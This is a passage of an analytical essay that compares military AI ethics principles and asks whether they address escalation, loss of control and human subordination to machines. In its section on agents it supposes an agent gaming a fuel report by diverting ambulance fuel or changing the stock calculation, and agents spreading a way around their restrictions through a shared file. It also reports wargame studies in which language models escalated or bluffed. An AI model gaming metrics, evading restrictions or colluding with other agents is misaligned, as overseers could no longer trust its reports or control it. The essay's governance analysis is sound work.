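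NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024 but kept the six principles. Only a summary was public at first, and it gave few details, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024). In that summary, NATO distinguished narrow AI, which performs specific tasks, from frontier models, which serve many purposes. Frontier models are hard to reconcile with the principle of reliability, which requires an AI application to have "explicit, well-defined use cases". A staff officer can use the same model to summarise a report and to rank targets. Allies could treat and test each use as a separate application, but the summary leaves that decision to them.

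### The United Kingdom's principles

The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) contains five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The ministry wrote them with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body, after consulting more than 100 experts over 18 months.

Human-centricity has no counterpart in the Pentagon's list. It requires the ministry to consider how a system affects people throughout the system's life, and the explanation expressly includes the targets of military action. The ministry must make those effects as positive as possible while "taking account of military necessity". This is a sensible instruction for a payroll system, but it is much less clear what it would require of a team designing a missile, beyond what the law of war already requires.

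The principle of responsibility is more definite. It makes people accountable for "outcomes", a word the Pentagon removed from its own version. The official designated to take responsibility for a system should accept it only if satisfied that they can exercise control in proportion to the risks. This gives a named person grounds for refusing a system.

Under the principle of understanding, the ministry accepts that some machine-learning systems are hard to explain, so it must be able to audit either the system or its outputs well enough to satisfy the people accountable for the system. The five principles require clearly defined means of human control, but they contain no equivalent of "governable" and do not mention switching a system off.

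For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, the ministry requires "context-appropriate human involvement". A person might supervise the weapon in real time or only set its operational limits beforehand. The ministry gave a ship's defences against hypersonic missiles as a case in which real-time supervision would be too slow. An annex says that the United Kingdom has no fully autonomous weapon systems, does not intend to develop them, and opposes systems without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement". This wording includes campaigners' language, but the standard is almost as flexible as the American one.

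### The Political Declaration, the REAIM summits and China

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November. It lists ten measures that endorsing states should implement. Many closely follow the Pentagon's principles, including those on unintended bias, auditable methods, well-defined uses and the ability to deactivate a misbehaving system. Under other, more specific measures, senior officials should oversee uses with serious consequences, training should reduce the risk of automation bias, and states should check that critical safety features have not degraded in systems that keep learning in service.

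The REAIM summits produced broader texts. The Call to Action from The Hague in 2023 invited governments to develop national frameworks and affirmed that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions in which they use AI. It warned that armed forces could lose an advantage by adopting AI too late and cause inadvertent harm by adopting it too early. The Blueprint for Action from Seoul in 2024 was closer to a set of principles. It called for lawful use, appropriate human involvement, safeguards against malfunction and bias, and relevant personnel who can understand and explain a system's outputs. The outcome document from A Coruña in 2026 again affirmed human responsibility and encouraged risk assessment, testing, training and clear chains of command. It also encouraged states to share information about their national oversight, where security allows.

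In a 2021 paper on military AI, China urged states, and major powers in particular, to act prudently, not to seek absolute military advantage, and to keep weapon systems under human control. In a 2022 working paper for the CCW, it described a class of unacceptable autonomous weapons and listed five characteristics: the weapon is lethal, it operates without human intervention throughout its task, nobody can terminate it, it kills indiscriminately, and it can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, the category is close to empty, because a manufacturer could avoid it by fitting an off switch, and few armed forces would want a weapon without one.

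The table compares the five main texts. "Independent oversight" means oversight by a body that the armed forces and their government do not control.

| | CCW, 2019 | NATO, 2021 | United Kingdom, 2022 | Political Declaration, 2023 | Seoul Blueprint, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human responsibility | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bias | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
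| Explainability | No | Yes | Partly: audit of systems or outputs | Partly: auditable methods and data | Yes |
| Testing | In passing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deactivation | No | Yes, as an example | No | Yes, as an example | General safeguards only |
| Named prohibitions | None | None | Weapons without context-appropriate human involvement | None | None |
| Independent oversight | None | None; a board of member states | None; an advisory panel with outside members | None; senior officials | None; national oversight |

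Much of this overlap exists because allies consulted one another and borrowed wording. In *Towards Responsible AI in Defence* (2023), Alisha Anand and Harry Deng of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, mapped and compared the AI principles that states had adopted. They saw the common ground as a possible starting point for shared international understanding. However, it is easier for states to agree on headings than on what those headings require.

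### What the texts leave open

None of the texts sets a minimum for human involvement. NATO and the Seoul text use "appropriate", the British policy uses "context-appropriate", and the CCW principles refer to a "range of factors", including the operational context. Moyes pointed out that this context could be a particular attack or something as broad as use at sea. For example, one ally could require an operator to examine every target for 30 seconds, while another could let its operators mark out an area and leave a weapon to search it for six hours. Both could claim to meet NATO's standard. NATO adopted common principles partly so that allied forces could work together, but these two might fight side by side under different rules.

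These principles forbid almost no uses. Britain comes closest by ruling out weapons without context-appropriate human involvement, but its defence ministry decides what each context requires. The ministry defended this approach by comparing AI to electricity, saying that planners of a new system start with what they want it to achieve and deal with the safety of its wiring later, through design and testing. The comparison works for hazards that engineers can remove, but it is less helpful when people object to a system's purpose, such as using software to choose which individuals to kill, because better engineering does not answer that objection.

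None of the texts gives an outside auditor access to military systems. The United Kingdom has involved outsiders the most, through an AI Ethics Advisory Panel with members from universities, industry and civil society. At its launch, the members included Moyes and an engineer from the arms manufacturer BAE Systems. But the senior official whom the panel advises also chairs it, and the Ministry of Defence states that the panel has no decision-making authority. As of 2022, the panel had played no part in policy on autonomous weapons or AI safety. The ministry does publish the panel's minutes, so outsiders can follow its discussions.

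In its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*, the UK Government promised to work with allies so that unsafe or unethical use of military AI is "identified, attributed and held to account". This promise was about misuse by adversaries, and the principles provide no comparable way for anyone else to hold British forces to account.

These instruments give no remedy to people harmed by military AI. A civilian who loses her house because a classifier mistook it for a depot cannot use any of them to demand an explanation, a review or compensation, and would have to rely on existing law. In *Comments for the DIB Consultation on AI Policy Principles*, Seth Lazar doubted that armed forces would ever owe foreigners an account of how their algorithms work. He thought that international law is more easily applied to results than to decision-making processes, and that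 states could hardly agree on which processes were acceptable. Even if he is right about explanations, somebody still has to investigate the result, and may need to know how the classifier worked to find out why the house was hit.

The texts also fail to rank their principles. For example, an ally might have to choose between two vehicle classifiers. Classifier A is right about 98% of vehicles, but nobody can explain its outputs. Classifier B is right about 94% and shows which features it relied on. For every 10,000 vehicles, A makes 200 errors and B makes 600. NATO's principle of reliability favours A, and its principle of explainability favours B. The law of war's duty of precaution gives a reason to prefer fewer errors, but the better choice depends on the operators. If B's explanations let them catch more than 400 of its errors and they catch none of A's, B is safer. A rule for such conflicts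 would require the ally to measure how many errors operators catch with each classifier before choosing.

### What scholars have proposed instead

Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, warned the Defense Innovation Board in its public consultation against copying the lists of principles that technology companies had published. A company mostly affects its customers and staff, while the Pentagon affects citizens, foreigners it is helping and foreigners it is at war with, and owes them different things. Soldiers routinely obey orders without an explanation, and forces at war routinely profile people, for example by treating men of military age with more suspicion. Lazar concluded that no general principle of explainability, fairness or privacy could apply across all of the Pentagon's work. Such a principle could be qualified with "to the extent feasible", but he doubted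 that it would still be a principle.

He proposed several rules of a different kind:

- Adopt AI only when its benefits clearly justify its moral risks and no less risky alternative offers comparable benefits (the principle of necessity).
- Train people to exercise their own critical judgment when they work with AI.
- Adopt AI where doing so would reduce the risk of civilian casualties.

Unlike most official texts, the rule of necessity would require a comparison with other options, including not using AI. Lazar also offered a way to estimate the moral risk, which rises with the stakes, how pervasive the system is, and how far it acts without human confirmation. Any one of these can make a system risky, so a decision-support system with little autonomy may still deserve close scrutiny if every headquarters relies on it.

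His argument about responsibility is more open to dispute. He accepted that AI generally dilutes responsibility, because many people contribute to a system and none can fully predict it. But he thought this mattered least in the armed forces, where commanders already answer for what their subordinates do. He saw an AI system as one more tool of a unit that acts as a group. He therefore found nothing intrinsically wrong with autonomous weapons, though he saw practical reasons, such as public trust and international coordination, for a rule against letting AI make life-and-death decisions. Moyes's criticism of the CCW principles applies here. A chain of command ensures that somebody will answer for the harm, but not that this person could have foreseen or prevented it. Commanders can question and discipline a subordinate, but with software they depend on other people's tests.

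In *Taming the Killer Robot*, Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt took nearly the opposite view of civilian ethics. They argued that the armed forces should adapt the standards civilian industry has developed, because self-driving cars and military vehicles raise similar problems, such as opaque software, biased data and fatal misrecognition. Their eleven principles include social legitimacy, compliance with national law, safety certification, the wellbeing of soldiers and care for the environment.

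The principle that a weapon should be "malfunction-ready" is the most concrete. The three scholars recalled a friendly-fire accident in 2007 with an Oerlikon gun. They suggested remedies such as hardware that isolates the fire-control unit, remote and manual shutdown, and automatic shutdown when a weapon recognises a known fault. These are much more detailed than the official wording on deactivation. They also described a minimal design, MinAI, in which software doesn't choose targets but may cancel or limit an attack that a person has ordered. It might abort a strike after detecting a Red Cross emblem or soldiers who have surrendered. The system could still be wrong, for example if an enemy painted a false emblem on a depot, but its typical error would be to hold fire.

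The shared civil and military approach is persuasive for engineering and testing, but it works less well for judging what a system is for, as Lazar argued. A car manufacturer tries to avoid hitting anyone, while a targeting team tries to hit some people and not others. A targeting system can therefore be certified as reliable even if the wrong people are on its list of targets.

Galliott and colleagues acknowledged that principles can be vague, can conflict and can go unenforced. They recommended resolving conflicts between principles by turning to the law of war and the ethics of just war. For enforcement, they wanted independent experts, who might work in secret and publish only redacted reports. They cited the bad publicity after Google's AI ethics board collapsed in little more than a week as evidence that such groups have influence. This evidence is weak because the publicity arose from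 a public dispute, and a panel working on classified systems could not easily attract similar attention.

Mariarosaria Taddeo, an Oxford philosopher who sat on the British panel, proposed five principles with McNeish and other colleagues in *Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence in National Defence* (2021): justified and overridable uses, just and transparent systems and processes, human moral responsibility, meaningful human control, and reliable AI systems. The first goes beyond most official lists. "Justified" requires a reason for using AI at all, much like Lazar's rule of necessity, and "overridable" requires that people be able to reverse what it does.

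In a later article, *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices*, Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas explain how an organisation should apply principles it has already adopted, using the British ones as their example. An independent ethics board with members from different backgrounds would first choose how finely to divide a system's life into stages. It would then derive specific requirements from each principle for each stage. Finally, it would set criteria for balancing the principles when they conflict, depending on the system's purpose and context. For the two classifiers above, the board could decide in advance how much accuracy an ally may give up for an explanation. This would provide the missing guidance on conflicts, but only if the ministry gave the board access and followed its decisions. The existing British panel cannot require the ministry to do either.

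### Whether detail follows later

Those who draft general principles can reasonably reply to these criticisms that broad wording lets many governments agree, and that armed forces can add the detail later in doctrine, standards and tests. NATO's text describes its principles as foundational to "more detailed AI best practices". Nikos Loutas, who heads NATO's data and AI policy, said the Review Board exists so that the principles are not just theoretical, according to the Philippine News Agency's *NATO's AI strategy focuses on responsible use*. CDEI, the British body that helped write its country's principles, agreed that principles are not enough. Its *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022) called for the ministry to implement them across the whole organisation.

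The United Kingdom is a good test because it did produce the detail. The Ministry of Defence published the current version of its directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024, almost two and a half years after the principles. The directive applies to all defence projects that include AI. It uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommended practice, a distinction most of the international texts don't make. Some chapters cover the stages of a system's life, from planning and data collection to verification and later modification, and others cover training, safety, security and suppliers. According to *Implementing dependable AI in defence*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, suppliers have to demonstrate their competence and provide assurance about where their data comes from.

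Under the directive, every major organisation in the ministry has also appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. These officers must make sure their organisations have the right processes, policies and ways of escalating problems. Project teams received a template for describing a model, a framework for managing ethical risks and sets of questions for checking a system. A team that follows all this will probably notice faults that a one-page list of principles would not reveal.

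However, the requirements are less strict than "must" suggests. A cover note describes the directive as an "aiming point or ideal end state", since many of the supporting tools were still in development. Organisations that could not yet comply were to understand the risk and plan how they would comply. Giving a large ministry time is realistic, but the note sets no general deadline, so a project could spend years working towards compliance.

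The directive also leaves the principles' open questions unanswered. It does not list acceptable and unacceptable systems, on the grounds that compliance depends on how a system does something rather than on what it does. The ministry concedes that some concepts may be impossible to deliver ethically but considers it much more likely that a team can find a way. This is plausible for most software, but not for a system designed to select civilians for attack based on their religion, which would be wrong however well it worked. The law of war already forbids such a weapon, but if the ministry relies on that law to rule it out, the ethical principles add no limit of their own.

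The directive still describes human involvement as "context-appropriate", but now presents it as the means of achieving meaningful human control. The senior officers work inside the organisations they check. No chapter deals with complaints or compensation for people outside the ministry. The ethical risk assessment is some progress, because it may alert a team to conflicts between principles. The policy may also change. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025), officials told the panel in December 2025 that the ministry's approach needed refreshing, and named resilience and clearer governance as possible areas for its work on responsible AI.

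So the drafters' reply is sound for procedure but much less so for limits. It also depends on someone having the authority to order more detail. A British minister has that authority, but the CCW's parties need consensus and have found adding detail far harder. In 2021 their experts considered whether to develop the eleven principles further but could not agree on any conclusions, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By December 2025 the experts had a much more specific draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which begins by characterising the weapons it covers. It was still provisional, on the understanding that no part had consensus until the whole text did.

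## Do the principles address long-term risks?

The Pentagon's principles address long-term risks only partly. Their wording on unintended behaviour is general enough to apply to an advanced system that escapes its operators' control. But they omit competition between states and the power of whoever commands an automated force. The Defense Innovation Board included escalation in its 2019 proposal, but the Department of Defense removed the word.

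### Five separate risks

Long-term risks have different causes, so a safeguard against one may do nothing about another. For example, an off switch could help if a system misbehaves, but not if a ruler uses an obedient system to crush opponents.

Loss of control means a system does something its operators did not intend and cannot readily correct or stop. A faulty image classifier makes mistakes, but it does not prevent people from fixing them. A more capable system that plans over many steps might find ways around its restrictions, or do damage before anyone notices.

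Less capable systems could still escalate a conflict faster than people can respond. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes an armed AI patrol on a border that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire, or recommends doing so. If the other side has a similar patrol, the fighting could escalate while both commanders are still working out who shot first.

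Competition can also make weapons less safe. If a government wants another 12 months to test a weapon but believes a rival will field its own in four, it may settle for three. If the rival reasons the same way, both end up with poorly tested weapons and neither gains a lead. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that uncertainty makes this worse, because policymakers who don't know how much AI weapons will matter may overestimate them to avoid falling behind. Whether states are in an arms race is disputed. According to *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), military spending on AI was "nowhere near large enough" to be called one. But that judgment was about budgets at the time, and governments can skip safety tests without spending much, since skipping them saves money.

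Another risk is that AI will concentrate power in whoever commands forces that need few people. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. Suppose that sealing off a city takes 1,000 soldiers, a tenth of whom would refuse to fire on protesters. The commander must expect 100 refusals and consider how they would affect the other 900 soldiers. If ten operators could do the same job with armed drones, the commander could pick ten people who would never refuse. The drones would be working as intended, so making them more reliable would not reduce this danger and might increase it.

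AI may not have this effect. The Defense Innovation Board expected the technology to spread widely, because open-source software, published research and rented computing power make it available to many states and non-state groups. An automated force also needs engineers, suppliers and maintenance crews, and some of them may refuse to help, as Google's employees did over Maven. But access to software doesn't provide protesters with armed drones, and a supplier's refusal may take months to have any effect, while a soldier's refusal to fire takes effect immediately.

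Finally, authority may pass to machines gradually, without an accident or a hostile ruler, as people come to rely on recommendations they could once have rejected.

### How far the principles cover each risk

The table shows whether the Board's proposal and the text the Department adopted cover each risk. A risk is "named" if the principles mention it, and covered "by interpretation" if their general wording can reasonably include it. Otherwise it is "absent", and the table gives the closest wording in the principles.

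| Risk | Board's proposal, 2019 | Department's text, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | By interpretation: "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | By interpretation: "unintended behavior" |
| Escalation at machine speed | Named: "escalatory" | By interpretation: "unintended consequences" |
| Competition that erodes safety | Absent; nearest words: "tested and assured" | Absent; nearest words: "testing and assurance" |
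| Concentration of power | Absent; nearest words: "remain responsible" | Absent; nearest words: "remaining responsible" |
| Gradual transfer of authority | By interpretation: "appropriate levels of judgment" | By interpretation: "appropriate levels of judgment and care" |

Whether the Department's text covers escalation depends on the word "consequences". Two robot border patrols could each return fire exactly as their designers planned and still start a war that neither government wanted. Neither system would have shown unintended behaviour, so the requirement to be able to switch it off might not apply. But the war would be an unintended consequence, and the principle also requires systems to be able to detect and avoid those. It is unclear how a patrol robot could detect that it is helping to start a war.

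The testing requirement gives some protection against haste. But it sets no minimum, so a department under pressure could shorten its trials and still claim to comply. Making personnel responsible does little to guard against concentration of power if the person they answer to is the one misusing the force.

Some of the other texts go further on particular risks. China's 2021 paper addressed competition by urging states not to seek absolute military advantage. Its 2022 paper came closest to naming loss of control, describing a weapon that nobody can terminate and that learns in ways exceeding human expectations. The Political Declaration's measure on automation bias partly addresses the gradual transfer of authority. NATO's principles and the Political Declaration both mention deactivation, so they cover loss of control much as the Pentagon's text does. None of the eleven CCW principles addresses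 how an automated force might change the balance of power within a state.

### How close the Board came on escalation

In its supporting document, the Defense Innovation Board explained how a "flash war" might begin. Time pressure leads armed forces to field systems they poorly understand. These systems are tightly coupled, so a change in one quickly affects the others. They also interact with an adversary's systems too fast for people to follow. The Board thought that growing reliance on machine learning in cyber operations, including retaliation against hackers, would add to the danger. It also expected AI to make it harder for states to signal their intentions. States do this through threats, military exercises and visible build-ups, but an adversary may misread what an AI system is doing or be unable to tell who sent it.

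The Board also wrote that decision-makers in a crisis need "off-ramps", usually political or diplomatic steps that ease tension, and that these take time to devise and communicate. To gain that time, it proposed military versions of the circuit breakers that halt trading on stock exchanges once prices hit preset thresholds. These might limit the type or amount of force a system can use, separate AI cyber systems from one another, or require several layers of authorisation. For instance, a system that defends a network could be free to block hostile traffic but need a senior officer's approval to disable a foreign server.

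In a footnote to this passage, the Board mentioned a 2019 proposal by two scholars associated with the US Air Force for an AI-based nuclear command system like Russia's Perimeter. Perimeter, known as the "dead hand", is meant to allow retaliation even if an attack kills the country's leaders. The director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and a former deputy secretary of defence had both said they personally opposed deploying such a system.

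In its fifth recommendation, the Board asked the Pentagon to fund research on competition and escalation, strategic stability and dangerous proliferation. The Board also wanted researchers to look for "positive-sum commitments between nations", meaning commitments that would benefit all rivals.

Another footnote cited *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, for the Washington think tank CNAS. Danzig predicted that the US national security establishment would repeatedly "lose control of what it creates". He meant accidents, sabotage and the unforeseen effects of complex systems interacting, so his argument does not depend on machines developing their own goals. He pointed out that deterrence discourages attacks but not accidents. Rivals also tend to acquire a new technology soon after its inventor, often with lower safety standards. Technological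 superiority may therefore increase the risk of losing control, even as it deters enemies.

Danzig thought that keeping "humans in the loop" was of "little and declining benefit", which challenges principles that rely heavily on human judgment. He recommended planning for accidents, designing systems that recover well from failure, and working with opponents on reporting systems, shared controls, contingency plans, norms and treaties. The Pentagon's principles include some of this design work but no cooperation with opponents.

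Very little of this material reached the principles. The Board kept only the word "escalatory" and left the circuit breakers as something the Department "ought to consider". It did not explain this choice directly, but its documents and its members' remarks suggest two reasons. It saw escalation as an old problem that AI might worsen, whereas the principles were supposed to be specific to AI. It was also reluctant to hold AI to a stricter standard than older weapons that nobody can call back.

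Board members also trusted the Pentagon's existing engineering culture. Milo Medin of Google said that the military cared a great deal about making its systems do what they should and that this "will not change with AI-based systems", according to Breaking Defense. The Board cited the Navy's nuclear-powered ships, which had accumulated more than 6,900 reactor-years without an accident. That record is impressive, but a ship's reactor doesn't have to interact with an enemy's reactor, and escalation comes from interactions between opposing systems.

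An exchange can halt trading for everyone at once, but no authority can halt both sides of a military confrontation, and a side that stops alone may be vulnerable. Limits on escalation would therefore work best as agreements between adversaries, while the Pentagon's principles are instructions to one side's personnel. This explains why the Board left some ideas to research, but not why the principles omit measures that a state can take alone, such as capping the force a system may use without new approval.

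### Why advanced AI seemed remote

Loss of control over advanced AI received even less attention than escalation, partly because many experts thought such AI was far off. In January 2017, JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, completed a study for the Pentagon titled *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*. It reported that most computer scientists saw claims about existential threats from AI as "at best uninformed".

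JASON reasoned that these fears concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), machines that could perform any intellectual task a human can. AGI was a small research area with no sign of a breakthrough. Deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress in AI, might advance AGI only modestly. JASON also distinguished autonomy in following rules from autonomy in setting goals. The submarine hunter Sea Hunter can follow a complex set of rules without a crew, but it cannot set its own goals, and JASON did not regard it as even a small step towards AGI. The study quoted a panel of prominent AI researchers who had found that nobody had built machines with lasting goals of their own, or was likely to in the near future.

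This was a reasonable account of AI in 2017. JASON covered unclassified basic research, heard mostly from academics, and accepted that AGI would matter to the Pentagon if it advanced significantly. It also considered ordinary deep learning weak on reliability, accountability and verifiability. But the study is a poor guide to present systems. JASON distinguished sharply between AI built for specific tasks and AGI, and today's general-purpose language models fall between the two. A system can also get out of control without being able to do everything a human can.

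Civilian guidelines had similar priorities. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020), Thilo Hagendorff reviewed 22 sets of guidelines and found that accountability, privacy and fairness appeared in about 80% of them, while topics such as AI's hidden social and environmental harms were rare. He observed that the most common aims were the easiest for engineers to turn into technical measures. This may partly explain the Pentagon's list as well. A team can measure a classifier's bias or document a dataset, but it has no comparable way to measure whether rivalry with another state is lowering its standards.

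### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have since tested how language models behave when they make or recommend decisions in a military crisis. In an early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models play invented nations in wargames. Most of the models escalated, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes these escalations as sudden and without a reliable pattern. The 2024 models are now out of date, so the study is mainly useful as a starting point.

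Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once. On every turn, both sides chose simultaneously. Each announced an intention and then picked an action, which did not have to match it, from a list ranging from total surrender to thermonuclear launch. Occasionally the simulation replaced an action with a more escalatory one to represent an accident, and only the side responsible knew it was accidental.

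Threats led the opponent to escalate more often than to comply. No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare, but Payne found that the taboo against nuclear weapons did nothing to restrain the models. GPT-5.2's win rate rose from 0% in open-ended games to 75% in games with a deadline, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 100% to 33%. An armed force that tested either model only in open-ended games would have badly misjudged the model's performance under time pressure.

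Twenty-one games is a small sample, and every game ended with a winner, which may have discouraged compromise. There were no human advisers to object. These models were players in one particular game, and a model that only drafts options for a general might behave differently.

Jensen and colleagues asked narrower questions on a much larger scale. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 were about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Changing the country and adding sentences to the scenarios produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force.

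The share of answers that chose a nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, but in only 1.9% of its answers. A model choosing at random would have picked a nuclear option 40% of the time, because two of the five options were nuclear. The models were restrained by comparison, though random choice is an undemanding standard.

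The models did much worse on consistency. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, though only the order of the options changed between runs. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate for three models. Jensen and colleagues caution that differences between countries may be strategically appropriate, and their scenarios have no correct answers.

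The Pentagon's principles would be hard to apply to advice of this kind. Testers can't measure its accuracy because, as with some other decision aids, there is no ground truth to compare it with. It is also unclear whether a recommendation to threaten nuclear force counts as "unintended behavior", since the system's job is to propose options. Testers could at least require consistency, for example by rejecting any model that changes its advice on more than one prompt in ten. This would exclude erratic models, but not models that consistently give bad advice.

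According to Jensen and colleagues, all the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have promised that humans will make any decision to launch a nuclear attack. A language model could still influence that decision beforehand, by shaping the assessment a leader reads or by omitting an option from the list the leader considers.

### Tools and agents

Critics can object more broadly that the principles were written for tools and do not fit general-purpose agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by choosing their own intermediate steps. The Defense Innovation Board treated AI systems as tools, and the principle of reliability depends on each having a well-defined use. The uses of an agent that can write software, send messages and search databases have no obvious boundary. The Board acknowledged that defining a domain of use could be "incredibly difficult" for some systems, particularly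 those that keep learning.

Suppose an army tells an AI agent to keep every depot's fuel above a certain level. The agent has access to the supply database, the ordering system and the software that produces the daily report. It might order more fuel, but it might also take fuel reserved for ambulances or change how the report calculates stocks. Each of these steps uses tools the army gave it and makes the report look better, so a commander who saw only the report would have no reason to switch the agent off.

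Testing would reveal some of this behaviour, but rare failures are hard to find. If an agent does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks, a trial of 1,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of revealing it. If 100,000 people then each give the agent one task a day, it will do something dangerous about ten times a day. Rare failures are also hard to find in a classifier, but testers at least know what kinds to look for, such as a missed tank or a false alarm, while with an agent they may not.

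Groups of agents could be even harder to test. Suppose the army runs 1,000 agents and relies on keeping them isolated. If the agents found a file they could all edit, an agent that had found a way around its restrictions could use the file to share the method with the rest. A trial of a single agent would not reveal this risk. The Board warned in 2019 that the ability to model emergent behaviour in systems with several agents was "not well understood".

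There is already some evidence that models will mislead others without being told to. In the crisis games, Payne found that models announced intentions they did not mean to follow. But the rules let announcements differ from actions, and bluffing an opponent is normal in such a contest, so the games do not show that an agent would deceive its own operators.

### Should the principles say more?

One reason to leave the principles as they are is that present harms deserve priority. Armed forces have limited numbers of testers and lawyers, and people are already dying in wars in which both sides use AI. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that a focus on extreme capabilities can let current weapons escape regulation. Proposed definitions often depend on "full autonomy" or "superhuman learning", so they exclude most weapons that exist or will exist soon. China's 2022 description of unacceptable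 weapons has the same weakness.

This is a good argument against rules that apply only to superhuman machines, but not against covering long-term risks. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want oversight to depend on how a system behaves. They would apply it to any system that needs machine learning to function, poses risks specific to AI, and contributes with some autonomy to targeting or to advice on lethal force. That test would cover many of today's drones as well as much more capable successors. They also count unpredictable escalation and arms races among the risks of weapons already in use, so choosing between present and future harms is partly a false choice.

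Defenders of the principles can also point out that the wording of "governable" already covers any AI system, however advanced. The Board wrote the principle with disobedient systems in mind, and general wording stays relevant longer than a list of specific dangers. But the principle sets the same requirements for a payroll program as for an agent that can rewrite its own software. It does not require anyone to test whether an agent evades its restrictions, or to limit what the agent can access until those tests are complete. The ability to shut a system down also helps only if someone notices the problem in time.

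The Board's supporting document was stricter on this point. It stated that the Pentagon should not use a system if deploying it to its full extent might lead to unintended harmful outcomes. Taken literally, this would rule out almost every system, since any of them might cause some harm. The adopted principles include neither this rule nor a narrower one barring systems whose worst failures nobody knows how to contain.

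A different objection is that talk of existential risk can itself make military AI less safe. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) bases this argument on the history of nuclear engineering. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped develop methods for deciding how much risk from a technology is acceptable. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks people accept in everyday life. He thought experts in a democracy should estimate the risks and let society decide which ones to accept, and he considered it a sign of autocracy when experts made that decision themselves.

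Khlaaf and Myers West, both of the AI Now Institute, argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have taken over this decision. They say these groups cite a race with China and speculative existential dangers to justify adopting AI quickly, with weaker standards than those for other military systems. They also accuse the groups of changing the meaning of established terms such as "safety case", which in engineering is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a specified use. For instance, a supplier might present its chatbot's refusal to explain how to make a bioweapon as proof of safety, though this would not show how often the same model misidentifies a hospital.

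Their warning about substitution is persuasive. If the Pentagon added a principle on catastrophic risk and then accepted a supplier's assurances about that risk instead of doing ordinary testing, its systems would become less safe. But the argument is about how people use the idea of existential risk, and it doesn't show that the risk is unreal. Concern about loss of control doesn't have to lead to faster adoption either. It led Danzig to recommend more resilient designs and cooperation with opponents.

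The existing principles set no acceptable failure rate for any system, ordinary or advanced, so the demand for explicit thresholds is also a criticism of them. The Pentagon could set a limit on how often an agent may exceed its authority, just as Starr proposed a limit on deaths from nuclear power. The limit would be hard to enforce because the most serious failures may be too rare to appear in tests. But if testers could not show that an agent met the limit, the Pentagon would at least have a reason to restrict what the agent could do.

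## Could people in armed forces become subordinate to machines?

People in armed forces could become subordinate to machines through ordinary purchases and working habits, while every official document still describes people as in charge. It is hard to tell how far this has gone, because the most relevant experiments involve cadets and civilians, and much of what outsiders know about targeting in recent wars comes from press reports.

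### Three forms of subordination

The plainest form of subordination is direct command, in which people carry out a machine's orders. For example, software might choose a target, calculate the aim and tell a gun crew when to fire.

Nominal approval is less obvious. A person approves a machine's recommendations but cannot assess them, for lack of time, information or knowledge.

An armed force as a whole becomes institutionally dependent on a machine when it can no longer function without the machine and so cannot refuse to use it. Its officers might still reject particular outputs. But if they discovered a serious fault in the system, they would have to keep using it, because nobody would know how to do the work another way.

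People can rely on equipment without becoming subordinate to it. Navies rely on radios, but a radio only carries a commander's decision, whereas targeting software helps determine that decision.

A chain of command would reveal people's subordination to machines only if machines commanded them directly. If a person nominally approved a machine's decision, an organisation chart would show an ordinary human decision, and it would not show dependence on machines at all. Inspectors would need other ways to find nominal approval and dependence.

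| Form | Hypothetical example | How an inspector could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct command | Software assigns targets to gun crews | Trace who or what issued the orders |
| Nominal approval | An officer approves 200 targets in a shift and rejects none | Plant known errors among the recommendations and count how many the officer catches |
| Institutional dependence | A headquarters disbands its planning staff after buying planning software | Switch the software off for a day and see what work continues |

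These forms can also reinforce one another. If officers approve whatever the software recommends, their headquarters has little reason to keep the analysts who could check it. Once those analysts have left, later officers have even less basis for rejecting a recommendation.

### Centaurs and minotaurs

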